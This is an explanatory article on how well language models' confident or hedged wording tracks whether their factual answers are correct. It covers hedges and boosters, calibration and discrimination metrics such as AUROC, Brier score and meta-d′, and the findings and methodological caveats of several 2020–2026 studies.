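# Assertive Tone and Answer Accuracy in Language Models

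## What it means for wording to match accuracy

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write replies to whatever a user types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and people ask them many factual questions. The replies use the same phrases that people use to express how sure they are, and some of the answers are false. A user who does not already know the answer often has little besides the phrasing to judge it by. Researchers studying assertive tone and accuracy examine whether answers that sound certain are right more often than answers that sound doubtful, and how often the certain-sounding answers are wrong.

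*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the question "What is the capital of Mauritania?" A model might reply "It's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", or "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott." All three replies name the correct city, but they give the reader different expectations. Someone who reads "I'm 100% certain" will see no point in checking, while someone who reads "I'm not sure, maybe" will probably look the capital up before relying on it. The plain "It's Nouakchott" includes no indication of how reliable it is, yet most readers would treat it much like the "100% certain" version.

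### Markers and decisiveness

In linguistics, an epistemic marker is a word or phrase that shows how sure the speaker is. A hedge, such as "maybe", weakens a claim, and a booster, such as "I'm 100% certain", strengthens it. Zhou and colleagues call these weakeners and strengtheners. A plain answer has no marker. In replies from several families of models, Zhou and colleagues identified 105 different hedges and 76 boosters, along with some in-between phrases that readers interpreted in quite different ways.

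*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) sorts hedges, which weaken a claim, into two groups. Attitudinal hedges, such as "I think" or "I suspect", show that the speaker holds the claim only weakly. Evidential hedges, such as "reportedly" or "perhaps", indicate that the speaker's evidence is of a kind people usually consider unreliable. Not every qualifying word is a hedge, since "Frankly, Jane left the party" commits the speaker to Jane's departure as fully as the sentence would without "frankly". The effect of "probably" depends on the question. "Jane probably left the party" is a hedged claim about Jane in reply to "Who left the party?", but an unhedged claim about a probability in reply to "Who probably left the party?" Counting hedging words will therefore sometimes misjudge how much a text hedges.

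Because markers vary in strength, dividing answers into hedged and unhedged loses information. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) instead uses a scale called decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would give to a claim being true, judging only from the response. Other papers call much the same thing assertiveness or linguistic confidence. Decisiveness is measured for each claim, so it can vary within one reply. In an example from *MetaFaith* (2025), "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", the profession is firm and the birth year tentative. Decisiveness also depends on the reader, because two people may interpret "I'm fairly confident" differently, so researchers usually average over readers or use a model in their place.

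### Why a plain answer counts as confident

Ordinary conversation suggests that a plain answer conveys confidence even when it contains no confidence marker. Several philosophers have held that a person who states something outright represents herself as knowing it, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* sets out the evidence. G. E. Moore noticed that "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true. He thought this was because the first half implies the knowledge that the second half denies. Peter Unger noted that a listener may ask anyone who makes a flat statement "How do you know?", and the speaker cannot avoid the question by replying that she never claimed to know. If she falls back on "I think so" or "probably", listeners take her to be weakening her original claim.

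Hedged statements work the opposite way. Benton and van Elswyk observe that "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know" is perfectly natural, whereas "Jane left the party, perhaps; indeed, I know this" is very odd. A hedge is useful only when the speaker isn't claiming to know.

Many people think it improper to say flatly, before a lottery draw, that a particular ticket will lose, even when it is overwhelmingly likely to lose. If they are right, a flat statement conveys more than high probability, and a model that answers without hedging whenever it is "probably right" overstates its case.

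Philosophers disagree about when a speaker may flatly state something. Some say the statement need only be true, others that the speaker need only have reasonable grounds for it, and others that the speaker must be certain. Kneer (2021), in *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan*, asked 1,091 people about this. In one story, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has since switched to a German one. Between 75% and 83% of participants in each country thought Bob should say that she drives an American car, so they required neither truth nor knowledge. In another story, a man at an airport tells a traveller that her flight leaves from gate 24. At least 96% of participants in each country approved of his saying so if he had read it on the departures list, but at most 12% did if he had only a hunch.

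Kneer's results weaken the claim that a plain statement must express knowledge, but they don't undermine the point that matters for language models, that people expect a speaker to have good grounds for an unqualified statement. His participants judged what a speaker may properly say, which differs slightly from what a listener goes on to believe. Whether people expect the same of a machine is an empirical question. Zhou and colleagues found that their participants relied on a model's plain answers about as readily as on its boosted ones.

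People's confidence labels do not always match the wording. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) had people label a chatbot's replies to trivia questions for both confidence and correctness. Asked for the tool used to sharpen a knife, the chatbot answered "It is called a whetstone". All three labellers marked the reply as low in confidence, though it expresses no doubt. Mielke and colleagues present this as a sign that human labels are not always reliable. The labellers could also see the official answer, "steel", which may have influenced how they judged the tone. Decisiveness is defined as a judgement from wording alone because a labeller's view of the content can easily affect their view of the tone.

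Studies also differ in which answers they count as confident. The error rate that Zhou and colleagues report for confident answers covers answers with boosters, and they discuss plain answers separately. In Mielke and colleagues' study, an answer can count as confident without a booster. A figure for "confident errors" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes plain answers.

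### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement in this field comes from the word "confidence", which can refer to several things. Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Tanzania and it replies, "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam." The figures in the table are invented, but Zhou and colleagues use this mistake as an example of a confident error.

| Quantity | How a researcher obtains it | Value for this reply |
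|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness | Ask readers how likely the claim is to be true, judging from its wording alone | 95% |
| Stated numeric confidence | Ask the model how sure it is, as a percentage | 80% |
| Internal confidence | Put the question to the model 20 more times and count the answers that do not contradict the first | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| Correctness | Check the answer against a reliable source | Wrong: the capital is Dodoma |

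An ordinary user sees only the wording. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) stress in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* that internal confidence is hidden in the model's computations, and that the assertiveness of the language is the reader's main indication of certainty. The model usually states a percentage only if someone asks for it. It generates that percentage like any other text, so the percentage is not guaranteed to match the internal figure. Numbers and wording can also overlap, because an answer can include a phrase such as "I am 90% sure". Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) count such a phrase as part of the wording in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*.

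Researchers can only estimate a model's internal confidence, and they do so in several ways. Repeated sampling, as in the table, treats a model as confident when it keeps giving the same answer. Another method uses the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in its output. A third trains a separate classifier on the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it runs. These methods can disagree, so a claim about a model's internal confidence depends on the method used to estimate it.

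None of them measures whether an answer is true. If the model had answered "Dar es Salaam" all 20 times, its internal confidence would have been 100% and the answer would still have been wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes". The plain wording would have been faithful, meaning that its decisiveness matched the model's internal confidence, but it would still have misled the user. Linguistic calibration instead compares the confidence that wording conveys with how often answers worded that way are correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also distinguishes matching a model's own confidence from matching the facts. Ghafouri and colleagues, however, introduce "epistemic calibration" as agreement between wording and internal confidence, then later describe it as agreement between wording and "actual reliability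 or correctness". The two coincide only when a model's internal confidence is a good guide to the truth.

### Calibration and discrimination

Mielke and colleagues introduced the term "linguistic calibration" in a paper first posted in 2020. They called a model linguistically calibrated if its expressions of doubt or confidence match the likelihood that its answers are wrong or right. Researchers already applied the idea of calibration to the numerical probabilities that neural networks produce, and Mielke and colleagues extended it to words. The chatbot they studied, when asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, might answer "Feathers, because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material." They connected linguistic calibration to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should try to say only what is true and what they have evidence for. A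 linguistically calibrated model would apply this maxim to what it conveys about its own knowledge. They had some success in building such a model.

Calibration can only be judged over many answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it can't show whether "60% likely" was accurate. Researchers can instead collect all the answers worded as "60% likely" and see whether about 60% of them are correct. A model can therefore be calibrated without being much help on any particular question.

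Wording can be perfectly calibrated without helping readers decide which answers to trust. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right, and begins every answer with "I think". If readers take "I think" to mean about a 60% chance of being right, their expectation equals the model's actual success rate. But they can't use the wording to tell the 60 correct answers from the 40 false ones. Yona and colleagues make the same point about a model that attaches a numerical confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time.

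The other model, a selective hedger, puts "I think" before 30 of its 40 wrong answers and 10 of its 60 right ones. This means 10 of its 40 hedged answers are right (25%), as are 50 of its 60 plain answers (about 83%). If readers still take "I think" to mean a 60% chance of being right, and a plain answer to mean 95%, both kinds of wording overstate its accuracy, and it is worse calibrated than the uniform hedger. But it is far more useful, because a reader who checks only its 40 hedged answers will catch 30 errors. Checking 40 of the uniform hedger's answers would catch 16 on average, because its wording doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

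The selective hedger has discrimination, meaning that its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of that confidence. Cognitive scientists who study how well people judge their own knowledge call the analogous property resolution. Poor discrimination is also harder for readers to correct for than poor calibration. With experience, someone could learn that the selective hedger's "I think" means a one-in-four chance of being right and adjust for it, but no amount of experience with the uniform hedger would reveal which of its answers are false. The selective hedger still gives ten false answers without any warning, and a user who has learned to rely on its hedges may be least likely to check those.

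Researchers disagree about how well models' wording matches their accuracy, and about which standard to use. One view is that tone is almost no guide to whether an answer is right. Much of the support for it comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, who found a stark mismatch between assertive language and accuracy. A milder view is that hedges are a weak but usable signal, since Zhou and colleagues found that confidently worded answers, though often wrong, were right more often than hedged ones. Yona and colleagues would judge wording against the model's internal confidence instead of the facts. Others compare models with people and argue that models are no worse, since people, as Mielke and colleagues note, routinely overestimate their accuracy on general knowledge questions.

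## How to measure whether wording predicts correctness

To measure whether firm wording goes with correct answers, researchers ask a model a set of questions, grade each answer as right or wrong, score how firm its wording is, and then check whether firmer answers are correct more often. Choices at every step can change the result.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, followed these steps with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked each of 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Their instructions asked only for accurate and concise answers, so any hedging was unprompted. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses two prompts, one that only requests an answer and another that tells the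 model to hedge if it is uncertain. The first shows what an ordinary user would see, and the second shows what a model's wording can convey when the model is asked to hedge.

### Grading the answers and scoring the wording

Many studies grade answers with a program that compares each one with a reference answer, and such programs make mistakes. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) analysed how these mistakes affect the results. If the mistakes are unrelated to the model's confidence, they obscure the result, and at worst make a useful confidence signal look no better than guessing. If they are correlated with confidence, they bias the result. Several of the seven grading methods they tested favoured short answers. Some measures of uncertainty also favour short answers, so these graders made them look better than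 they were. Under such graders, answer length alone looked like a competitive measure of uncertainty, but it ranked last when a language model did the grading.

In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) withdrew an earlier finding because of grading errors. The automatic grader had marked 53% of one model's correct answers wrong, and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. Under that grading, the more accurate a model was, the less well its confidence predicted its errors. With better grading, this pattern weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on another. Studies of wording are open to the same problem because hedges make answers longer. A grader that struggles with long answers will mark too many hedged ones wrong, so hedges will seem to predict errors better than they do.

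Scoring the wording can introduce errors. The simplest scorer counts words from a list, but the lists in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) include "always" and "relatively", which often have nothing to do with how sure a speaker is. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), a classifier trained on human ratings matched people's judgements more closely than language models acting as judges did. Tao, Dong and colleagues noticed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) that their judge model tended to rate badly formatted answers as uncertain. Small models produced many such answers and got many of them wrong, so their wording seemed to predict correctness even though the judge was largely detecting bad formatting.

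### Two error figures from the same answers

An invented example shows how researchers relate the scores to the grades. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It hedges 6 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones, and states the rest plainly.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged | 54 | 30 | 84 |
| Hedged | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The confident error rate, with plain answers counted as confident, is the share of unhedged answers that are wrong:

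Confident error rate = unhedged wrong answers ÷ all unhedged answers = 30 ÷ 84 = 35.7%

Hedged answers are wrong 62.5% of the time (10 of 16), so a hedge is a genuine warning. The model seldom gives that warning, though, as the unhedged share of errors makes clear:

Unhedged share of errors = unhedged wrong answers ÷ all wrong answers = 30 ÷ 40 = 75%

Both percentages come from dividing the same 30 answers by different totals. A user deciding whether to trust a plain answer needs the 35.7%. A developer measuring what share of the model's errors reach users without a warning needs the 75%. The two are easy to confuse, and misreading "75% of errors sound confident" as "75% of confident answers are wrong" would more than double the true rate in this example.

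### AUROC

Neither percentage shows how well the wording separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that never hedges has a confident error rate equal to its overall error rate, which may be low even though its wording doesn't help readers tell which answers are right. Researchers mostly measure this separation, called discrimination, with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve comes from signal detection theory, and Fleming and Lau (2014) explain how to draw it from confidence ratings in *How to measure metacognition*. One picks a cut-off for "high confidence", plots the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it, and repeats this for every possible cut-off.

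The area under that curve has a simpler meaning. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the chance that the right one has the firmer wording, with a tie counting half:

AUROC = P(right answer firmer) + ½ × P(both equally firm)

The example contains 60 × 40 = 2,400 such pairs. In 540 of them (54 × 10), the right answer is plain and the wrong one hedged. In 180 (6 × 30), the right answer is hedged and the wrong one plain. The remaining 1,680 pairs are ties, which count as half each and add 840. AUROC is therefore (540 + 840) ÷ 2,400 = 0.575. Guessing at random would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1, so this model's wording predicts correctness only slightly better than chance.

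When wording has just two levels, the calculation shrinks to a comparison of hedging rates:

AUROC = 0.5 + ½ × (share of wrong answers hedged − share of right answers hedged)

Here the AUROC is 0.5 + ½ × (0.25 − 0.10) = 0.575. The selective hedger from the previous section, which hedged 30 of its 40 wrong answers and 10 of its 60 right ones, would score 0.79. Sadi and colleagues' five models were much closer to the model in the table. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and their AUROC was 0.56 on a scale with three levels of firmness.

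### Calibration error and the Brier score

AUROC uses only the order of the wordings. Measuring calibration requires a number for each, so suppose that readers take a plain answer to be 95% likely to be true and a hedged one 50%. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by decisiveness, finds the gap between decisiveness and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

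ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |decisiveness − accuracy|

Of the 84 unhedged answers, 64.3% are right, which is 30.7 percentage points below the confidence their wording conveys. Of the 16 hedged answers, 37.5% are right, which is 12.5 points below. The calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.84 × 0.307 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 0.278. Because accuracy falls short in both groups, the wording overstates the model's accuracy by about 28 points on average. Scores from a judge model can take many values, so researchers sort them into bins, and Tao and colleagues used ten.

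The Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used, penalises each answer separately. It is the average squared distance between decisiveness and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (decisiveness − outcome)²

A plain answer scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 if it is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong. A hedged answer scores 0.25 either way. The average score is 0.312, and lower is better. A model that attached "60% sure" to every answer would score 0.24, so this model's wording, as readers interpret it, does worse than a fixed number that doesn't distinguish between answers.

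Fleming and Lau describe how the Brier score splits into parts that explain such results:

Brier score = outcome variance + calibration − resolution

Outcome variance is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is largest when a model is right half the time. The calibration term is the weighted average of the squared gaps between decisiveness and accuracy. Resolution is the weighted average of the squared distances between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it grows as the wording sorts answers into better and worse groups. In the example, the parts are 0.240 + 0.082 − 0.010. Sorting the answers lowers the total by only 0.010, while overstating them raises it by about eight times as much.

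### How accuracy changes the confident error rate

Suppose a better model answers 1,000 questions and gets 90% of them right, while hedging at the same rates as before. It hedges 90 of its 900 right answers and 25 of its 100 wrong ones. Of the 885 unhedged answers, 75 are wrong, so the confident error rate falls from 35.7% to about 8.5%. The unhedged share of errors is still 75% and AUROC is still 0.575. A user would be right to trust this model's unhedged answers more, but its tone is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones than the weaker model's.

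Before we consider wording, the odds that an answer is wrong are 40 to 60 for the first model and 10 to 90 for the second. In both models, wrong answers are plain 75% of the time and right answers 90% of the time, so learning that an answer is plain multiplies the odds of error by 0.75 ÷ 0.90, or five-sixths. Learning that an answer is hedged multiplies them by 0.25 ÷ 0.10, or 2.5. Because the starting odds differ, a hedged answer from the first model is usually wrong, while a hedged answer from the second is right 78% of the time.

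A drop in the confident error rate from one generation of models to the next is therefore no evidence that their wording has improved. Calibration error can mislead in the same way. In the example, it falls from 0.278 to 0.063 because the accuracy of the better model's plain answers is much closer to the 95% that readers already assumed.

### Sensitivity, bias and meta-d′

Psychologists faced these problems earlier, when they asked people to rate their confidence in their own answers. Fleming and Lau distinguish sensitivity, another name for discrimination, from bias, a general tendency to give high or low ratings. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. This person has perfect sensitivity, because the ratings always separate right answers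 from wrong ones, but severe bias.

A real model can also have fair sensitivity and still be biased. In *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) give an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5's confidence on multiple-choice questions and a calibration curve showing that the model is overconfident.

In principle, bias does not affect AUROC, because raising every confidence score by the same amount leaves their order unchanged. This is less true when wording has only two levels. The model in the worked example hedges 16 times in 100. Even if all 16 hedges fell on wrong answers, its AUROC would be only 0.70, because the other 24 wrong answers would still tie with the right ones. Fleming and Lau describe an extreme case, a person so modest that they rate their confidence as low on every answer. Those ratings cannot show whether the person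 can tell their right answers from their wrong ones. A low AUROC for wording may likewise mean that a model rarely hedges, regardless of how much information it has about its errors.

Sensitivity also depends on the difficulty of the task. Someone who guesses at random on a two-choice test is right half the time but has no way to tell which guesses were right. On easier tasks, confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better. Unlike the confident error rate, AUROC does not change with accuracy as long as the hedging rates for right and wrong answers stay the same, but the difference between those rates tends to grow as a task gets easier.

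Meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") is psychologists' correction for task difficulty. It starts from d′, a measure of performance on a task with two possible responses, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2.

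Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence when rating confidence, would produce the observed ratings. If the model has a d′ of 2, but its ratings separate its right and wrong answers only as well as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4, its meta-d′ is 1.4 and the ratio meta-d′ ÷ d′ is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret this ratio as 70% efficiency, meaning that 30% of the evidence used for the answers was not used for the confidence ratings.

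Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 each time. The ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so none of the models used all of its evidence. AUROC closely followed task performance, with a rank correlation of 0.9 between AUROC and d′. The two measures could also rank two results in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek judging sentiment had a higher AUROC than Mistral telling spoken sentences from written ones, but a lower ratio.

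Most questions that people put to chatbots are open-ended, and meta-d′ does not suit them. A question such as "What is the capital of Tanzania?" has no pair of responses from which to calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. Cacioli argues that forcing open-ended answers into the formula drives the ratio towards 1 whatever the quality of the confidence signal, and so uses a measure from information theory instead:

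Metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) ÷ H(correctness)

The denominator, H, is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence signal. The numerator, I, is how much the signal reduces that uncertainty. In the worked example, knowing whether an answer is hedged removes about 3% of the uncertainty. Cacioli used token probabilities instead of wording as the signal and found reductions of 15% to 30% for four small models on trivia questions.

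### Choices that change the figures

The following table shows how the worked example changes when researchers or readers make different choices. In the two rows on refusals, the model replies "I don't know" to ten of the questions it had answered with a hedge. Eight of those ten answers had been wrong.

| Version of the example | Confident error rate | Unhedged share of errors | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
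|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.7% | 75% | 0.575 | 0.278 | 0.312 |
| Easier questions, same hedging rates | 8.5% | 75% | 0.575 | 0.063 | 0.098 |
| Ten refusals, left out | 35.7% | 94% | 0.497 | 0.298 | 0.319 |
| Ten refusals, counted as hedged errors | 35.7% | 71% | 0.608 | 0.298 | 0.312 |
| Readers take plain answers as 65% likely | 35.7% | 75% | 0.575 | 0.026 | 0.233 |

**Refusals.** The model that refuses gives eight fewer false answers, but its AUROC drops to chance if researchers exclude the refusals, because they have replaced most of its useful hedges. If researchers count the refusals as hedged errors, the AUROC is 0.608. For this reason, Sadi and colleagues report both coverage, the share of questions a model attempts, and the error rate among attempted answers. In their study, coverage fell from 98.3% to 66.3% when a key detail was missing, since the models often asked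 what the user meant. Wrong answers fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5% of all questions, but the error rate among attempted answers rose from 39.1% to 52.0%.

In the first set of grades, two raters marked most replies that asked for the missing detail as wrong answers. They agreed closely with each other because both made the same mistake. A later check removed 247 replies from the graded answers, 238 of them to incomplete questions. If those 238 had counted as errors, the error rate on incomplete questions would have been about 68%.

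**Choice of questions.** Harder questions raise the confident error rate even if a model's hedging habits stay the same. On complete questions, Sadi and colleagues' models got 18.4% of their answers wrong on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia, and 45.3% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Faulty questions can also raise it. Fourteen of the 142 questions referred to multiple-choice options that the models never saw, and the models got 91.8% of those wrong when they answered. Without them, the overall error rate on complete questions drops from 39.1% to 34.1%. A confident error rate therefore depends on both the model and the questions, so rates from different question sets are a poor basis for comparing models.

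Pooling datasets can make hedging predict errors even when it doesn't within any single dataset. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and hedges 10% of its answers. On 100 hard questions, it gets 40 right and hedges 50%. Within each set, it hedges right and wrong answers at the same rate, so AUROC is exactly 0.5. In the combined set, it has hedged 31 of 70 wrong answers but only 29 of 130 right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.61. The AUROC rises because hedges and errors are both more common on the hard questions. Pooling also makes calibration look better. Hedged answers are right 90% of the time on the easy set and 40% on the hard one, but 48% overall, which is close to the 50% that readers expect.

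*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) measures this effect for a confidence score based on token probabilities, using repeated attempts at the same questions. Concordance, the same kind of figure as AUROC, was 0.583 when a right and a wrong attempt at the same question were compared, and 0.801 when the attempts were at different questions. Pairs from different questions made up 99% of the total, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799. Pooling can also change which method appears best. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, compared 35 ways of estimating one model's uncertainty on four tasks. In 66 comparisons, one method beat another on each task but lost to it under some mixture of the tasks.

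A figure pooled across subjects is still useful for people who ask a chatbot about many subjects, since they benefit from hedges that mark the subjects on which it is weak. But it does not show whether hedges distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a single subject, which is what someone who asks only about tax law needs to know.

The last row of the table uses the same model text but assumes that readers take a plain answer to be 65% likely to be true instead of 95%. This lowers calibration error from 0.278 to 0.026, so the model counts as nearly calibrated instead of overconfident. Zhou and colleagues found that people rely on plain answers almost as readily as on boosted ones, which supports the 95% figure. But a study that assumes either figure without asking readers has partly assumed its result.

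The other figures depend on whether plain answers count as confident. Sadi and colleagues sorted answers into three levels: "assertive" for boosted answers, "hedged" for phrases such as "I think", and "qualified" for everything between, including all plain statements and some mild hedges such as "likely". Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were assertive, while 73.2% were qualified. A researcher who counts only assertive answers as confident could report that about one error in fifty sounded confident, while one who counts everything not labelled hedged would report three in four. The raters also found the levels hard to apply. Their first attempt gave a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and it reached 1 only after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. By then they had learned to apply the same rule, but users who have never seen it may hear the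 answers differently.

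## How often confidently worded answers are wrong

In late May 2026, Sadi and colleagues put their 142 questions, each in a complete and an incomplete version, to Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 3 27B. The models gave about 1,170 answers, not counting refusals and requests for clarification. Roughly 970 of these had no hedge, and 40.2% of those were wrong, compared with 64.0% of the 200 or so hedged answers.

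Hedged answers were therefore more likely to be wrong, but two in five unhedged answers were wrong too. Because the models rarely hedged, 75.3% of their wrong answers had no hedge, and these unhedged errors made up about a third of all the answers they gave.

As the previous section showed, only about 2% of the wrong answers contained a booster. The 40.2% figure is therefore an error rate for confident answers only if readers regard plain and mildly qualified statements as confident.

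The share of errors stated without a hedge ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Gemma 4 hedged 39% of its errors, compared with 19% for the older Gemma 3, although the two had similar error rates on complete questions. Gemma 4 may be better at hedging specifically when it is wrong, or it may only hedge more often in general. The paper does not report hedging of right answers separately for each model, so its results do not show which explanation is correct.

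### How far the 2026 figures can be trusted

Sadi and colleagues filed their hypotheses with the Open Science Framework, a public registry for research plans, before they scored any responses. This guards against choosing a hypothesis to fit the results, but less so for the finding on tone than for the others. Two of the hypotheses required gaps of at least 15 and 10 percentage points, while the one on tone was only that "when a model is wrong it still sounds sure of itself", with no threshold. The models hedged wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones, but Sadi and colleagues still count the hypothesis as supported because most errors sounded as sure as most correct answers.

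The registered plan also included asking the same question several times to see whether the answer changed. The researchers did not do this, so the study cannot show whether the unhedged errors were consistent answers or guesses that would have changed on another attempt.

Two of the authors graded the replies without seeing which model had produced each one. They agreed about correctness on 92.5% of the 120 factual replies that both graded, though the later check described in the previous section found that they had both made the same mistake. The figures here replace those in an earlier release of the study, which were published before that correction.

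The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level. They tested only in English and included no proprietary models. A user of a leading commercial chatbot with reasoning turned on may see a different error rate and different hedging.

### Questions with a missing detail

The incomplete questions test whether readers can tell from a model's wording that it had to guess what the user meant. The five models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time, with little variation between models, and answered the rest of the questions.

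Removing the detail made answers less accurate. In 469 cases, a model answered both the complete and incomplete versions of a question. It was right only on the complete version in 97 of these cases, and right only on the incomplete version in 20.

The models hedged wrong answers only slightly more often when the question was incomplete (27.3%) than when it was complete (22.3%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also hedged right answers more often when the question was incomplete (16.4% against 8.2%), so the extra hedging did little to distinguish correct guesses from incorrect ones. The models pointed out missing information or stated their assumptions in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions.

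These percentages imply that unhedged answers were wrong about 35% of the time on complete questions and nearly 49% of the time on incomplete ones. Hedged answers were wrong about 64% of the time on both, so the increase in errors on incomplete questions was among the answers that gave no warning. Sadi and colleagues label this part of their analysis exploratory, meaning they had not registered it in advance, and their incomplete questions vary in how much they leave out. But people often leave out details when they type a question, so an error rate from carefully written test questions may understate the rate they encounter.

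### Boosted answers from the models of 2023

The best-known figure on confident errors is an older one from Zhou and colleagues, who found that 47% of answers with boosters were wrong. Between June and November 2023, they tested nine models: three from OpenAI, including GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude. They asked each model 284 questions from MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, using 49 different prompts for each question, for a total of 125,244 queries. They then used text patterns to find hedges and boosters in the replies, revising the patterns until manual checks showed more than 90% accuracy.

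Answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, when random guessing would score 25%. Boosters were therefore some evidence that an answer was right, but answers with boosters such as "I'm certain" were still wrong nearly as often as they were right. In a 2020 study by Mielke and colleagues, only 14% of a chatbot's confident answers were correct, but that chatbot was a much weaker system answering different questions.

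The 47% does not describe what ordinary users saw in 2023, because nearly all of the prompts asked for something extra:

| Prompt type | Number of prompts | Replies with any marker |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1 | 5% |
| Asks for reasoning | 8 | 16% |
| Asks for markers, with or without reasoning | 40 | 65% |

When the prompt contained only the question, 95% of replies were plain. Across the other 48 prompts, about 20% of replies had a booster and 14% had a hedge, while many of the rest had phrases that fell in between or no marker. The 47% error rate applies to the replies with a booster, most of which came from prompts that asked the model to say how sure it was.

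Of the 16 prompts that asked for both markers and reasoning, half asked for wording that expressed doubt and half for wording that expressed certainty, as in "Using expressions of certainty, explain your thought process step by step." A booster in reply to that prompt may show only that the model followed the instruction. Mixing such replies with the others probably makes boosters look less informative than they would if the model had chosen its own wording.

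Zhou and colleagues also report that 17% of all wrong answers contained a booster. If this covers the same replies as the 20% figure, about 55% of all replies were wrong, and answers with a booster were only somewhat more reliable than average. Hedged answers differed more from the average, with 68% of them wrong.

### How readers treat plain answers

Zhou and colleagues used a game to test how readers treat plain answers. In the game, an AI agent called Marvin answers questions about the capitals of little-known countries. In the first version, 25 people in the United States saw 106 questions, each with only the opening of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They had only this wording to guide them when choosing whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

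Participants chose to rely on Marvin 89.4% of the time when the reply had a booster, 86.3% when it was plain, and 9.5% when it had a hedge. The similar rates for boosted and plain replies support counting plain answers as confident. They also make the 40.2% error rate in Sadi and colleagues' study more worrying than it would be if readers treated plain statements with caution.

The figures measure how often people relied on an answer, which is different from how likely they thought it was to be true. A person who thinks Marvin is 70% likely to be right might rely on him every time, so 86.3% reliance does not mean that people thought plain answers were 86.3% likely to be true.

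Readers also relied on answers far more often when the phrasing came from the middle of the scale than when it was a strong hedge. They relied on "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, but on "I believe it's" 64% of the time, "It is likely it's" 68% and "I'm fairly confident it's" 72%. Sadi and colleagues counted "likely" as unhedged, and these results suggest that readers treat it more that way than as a warning. The results also suggest that some phrases a researcher would record as hedges do not stop most people from relying on the answer.

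In three more versions of the game, new groups of 25 people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. When boosters always came with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, people learned the pattern and made the best choice 97% of the time.

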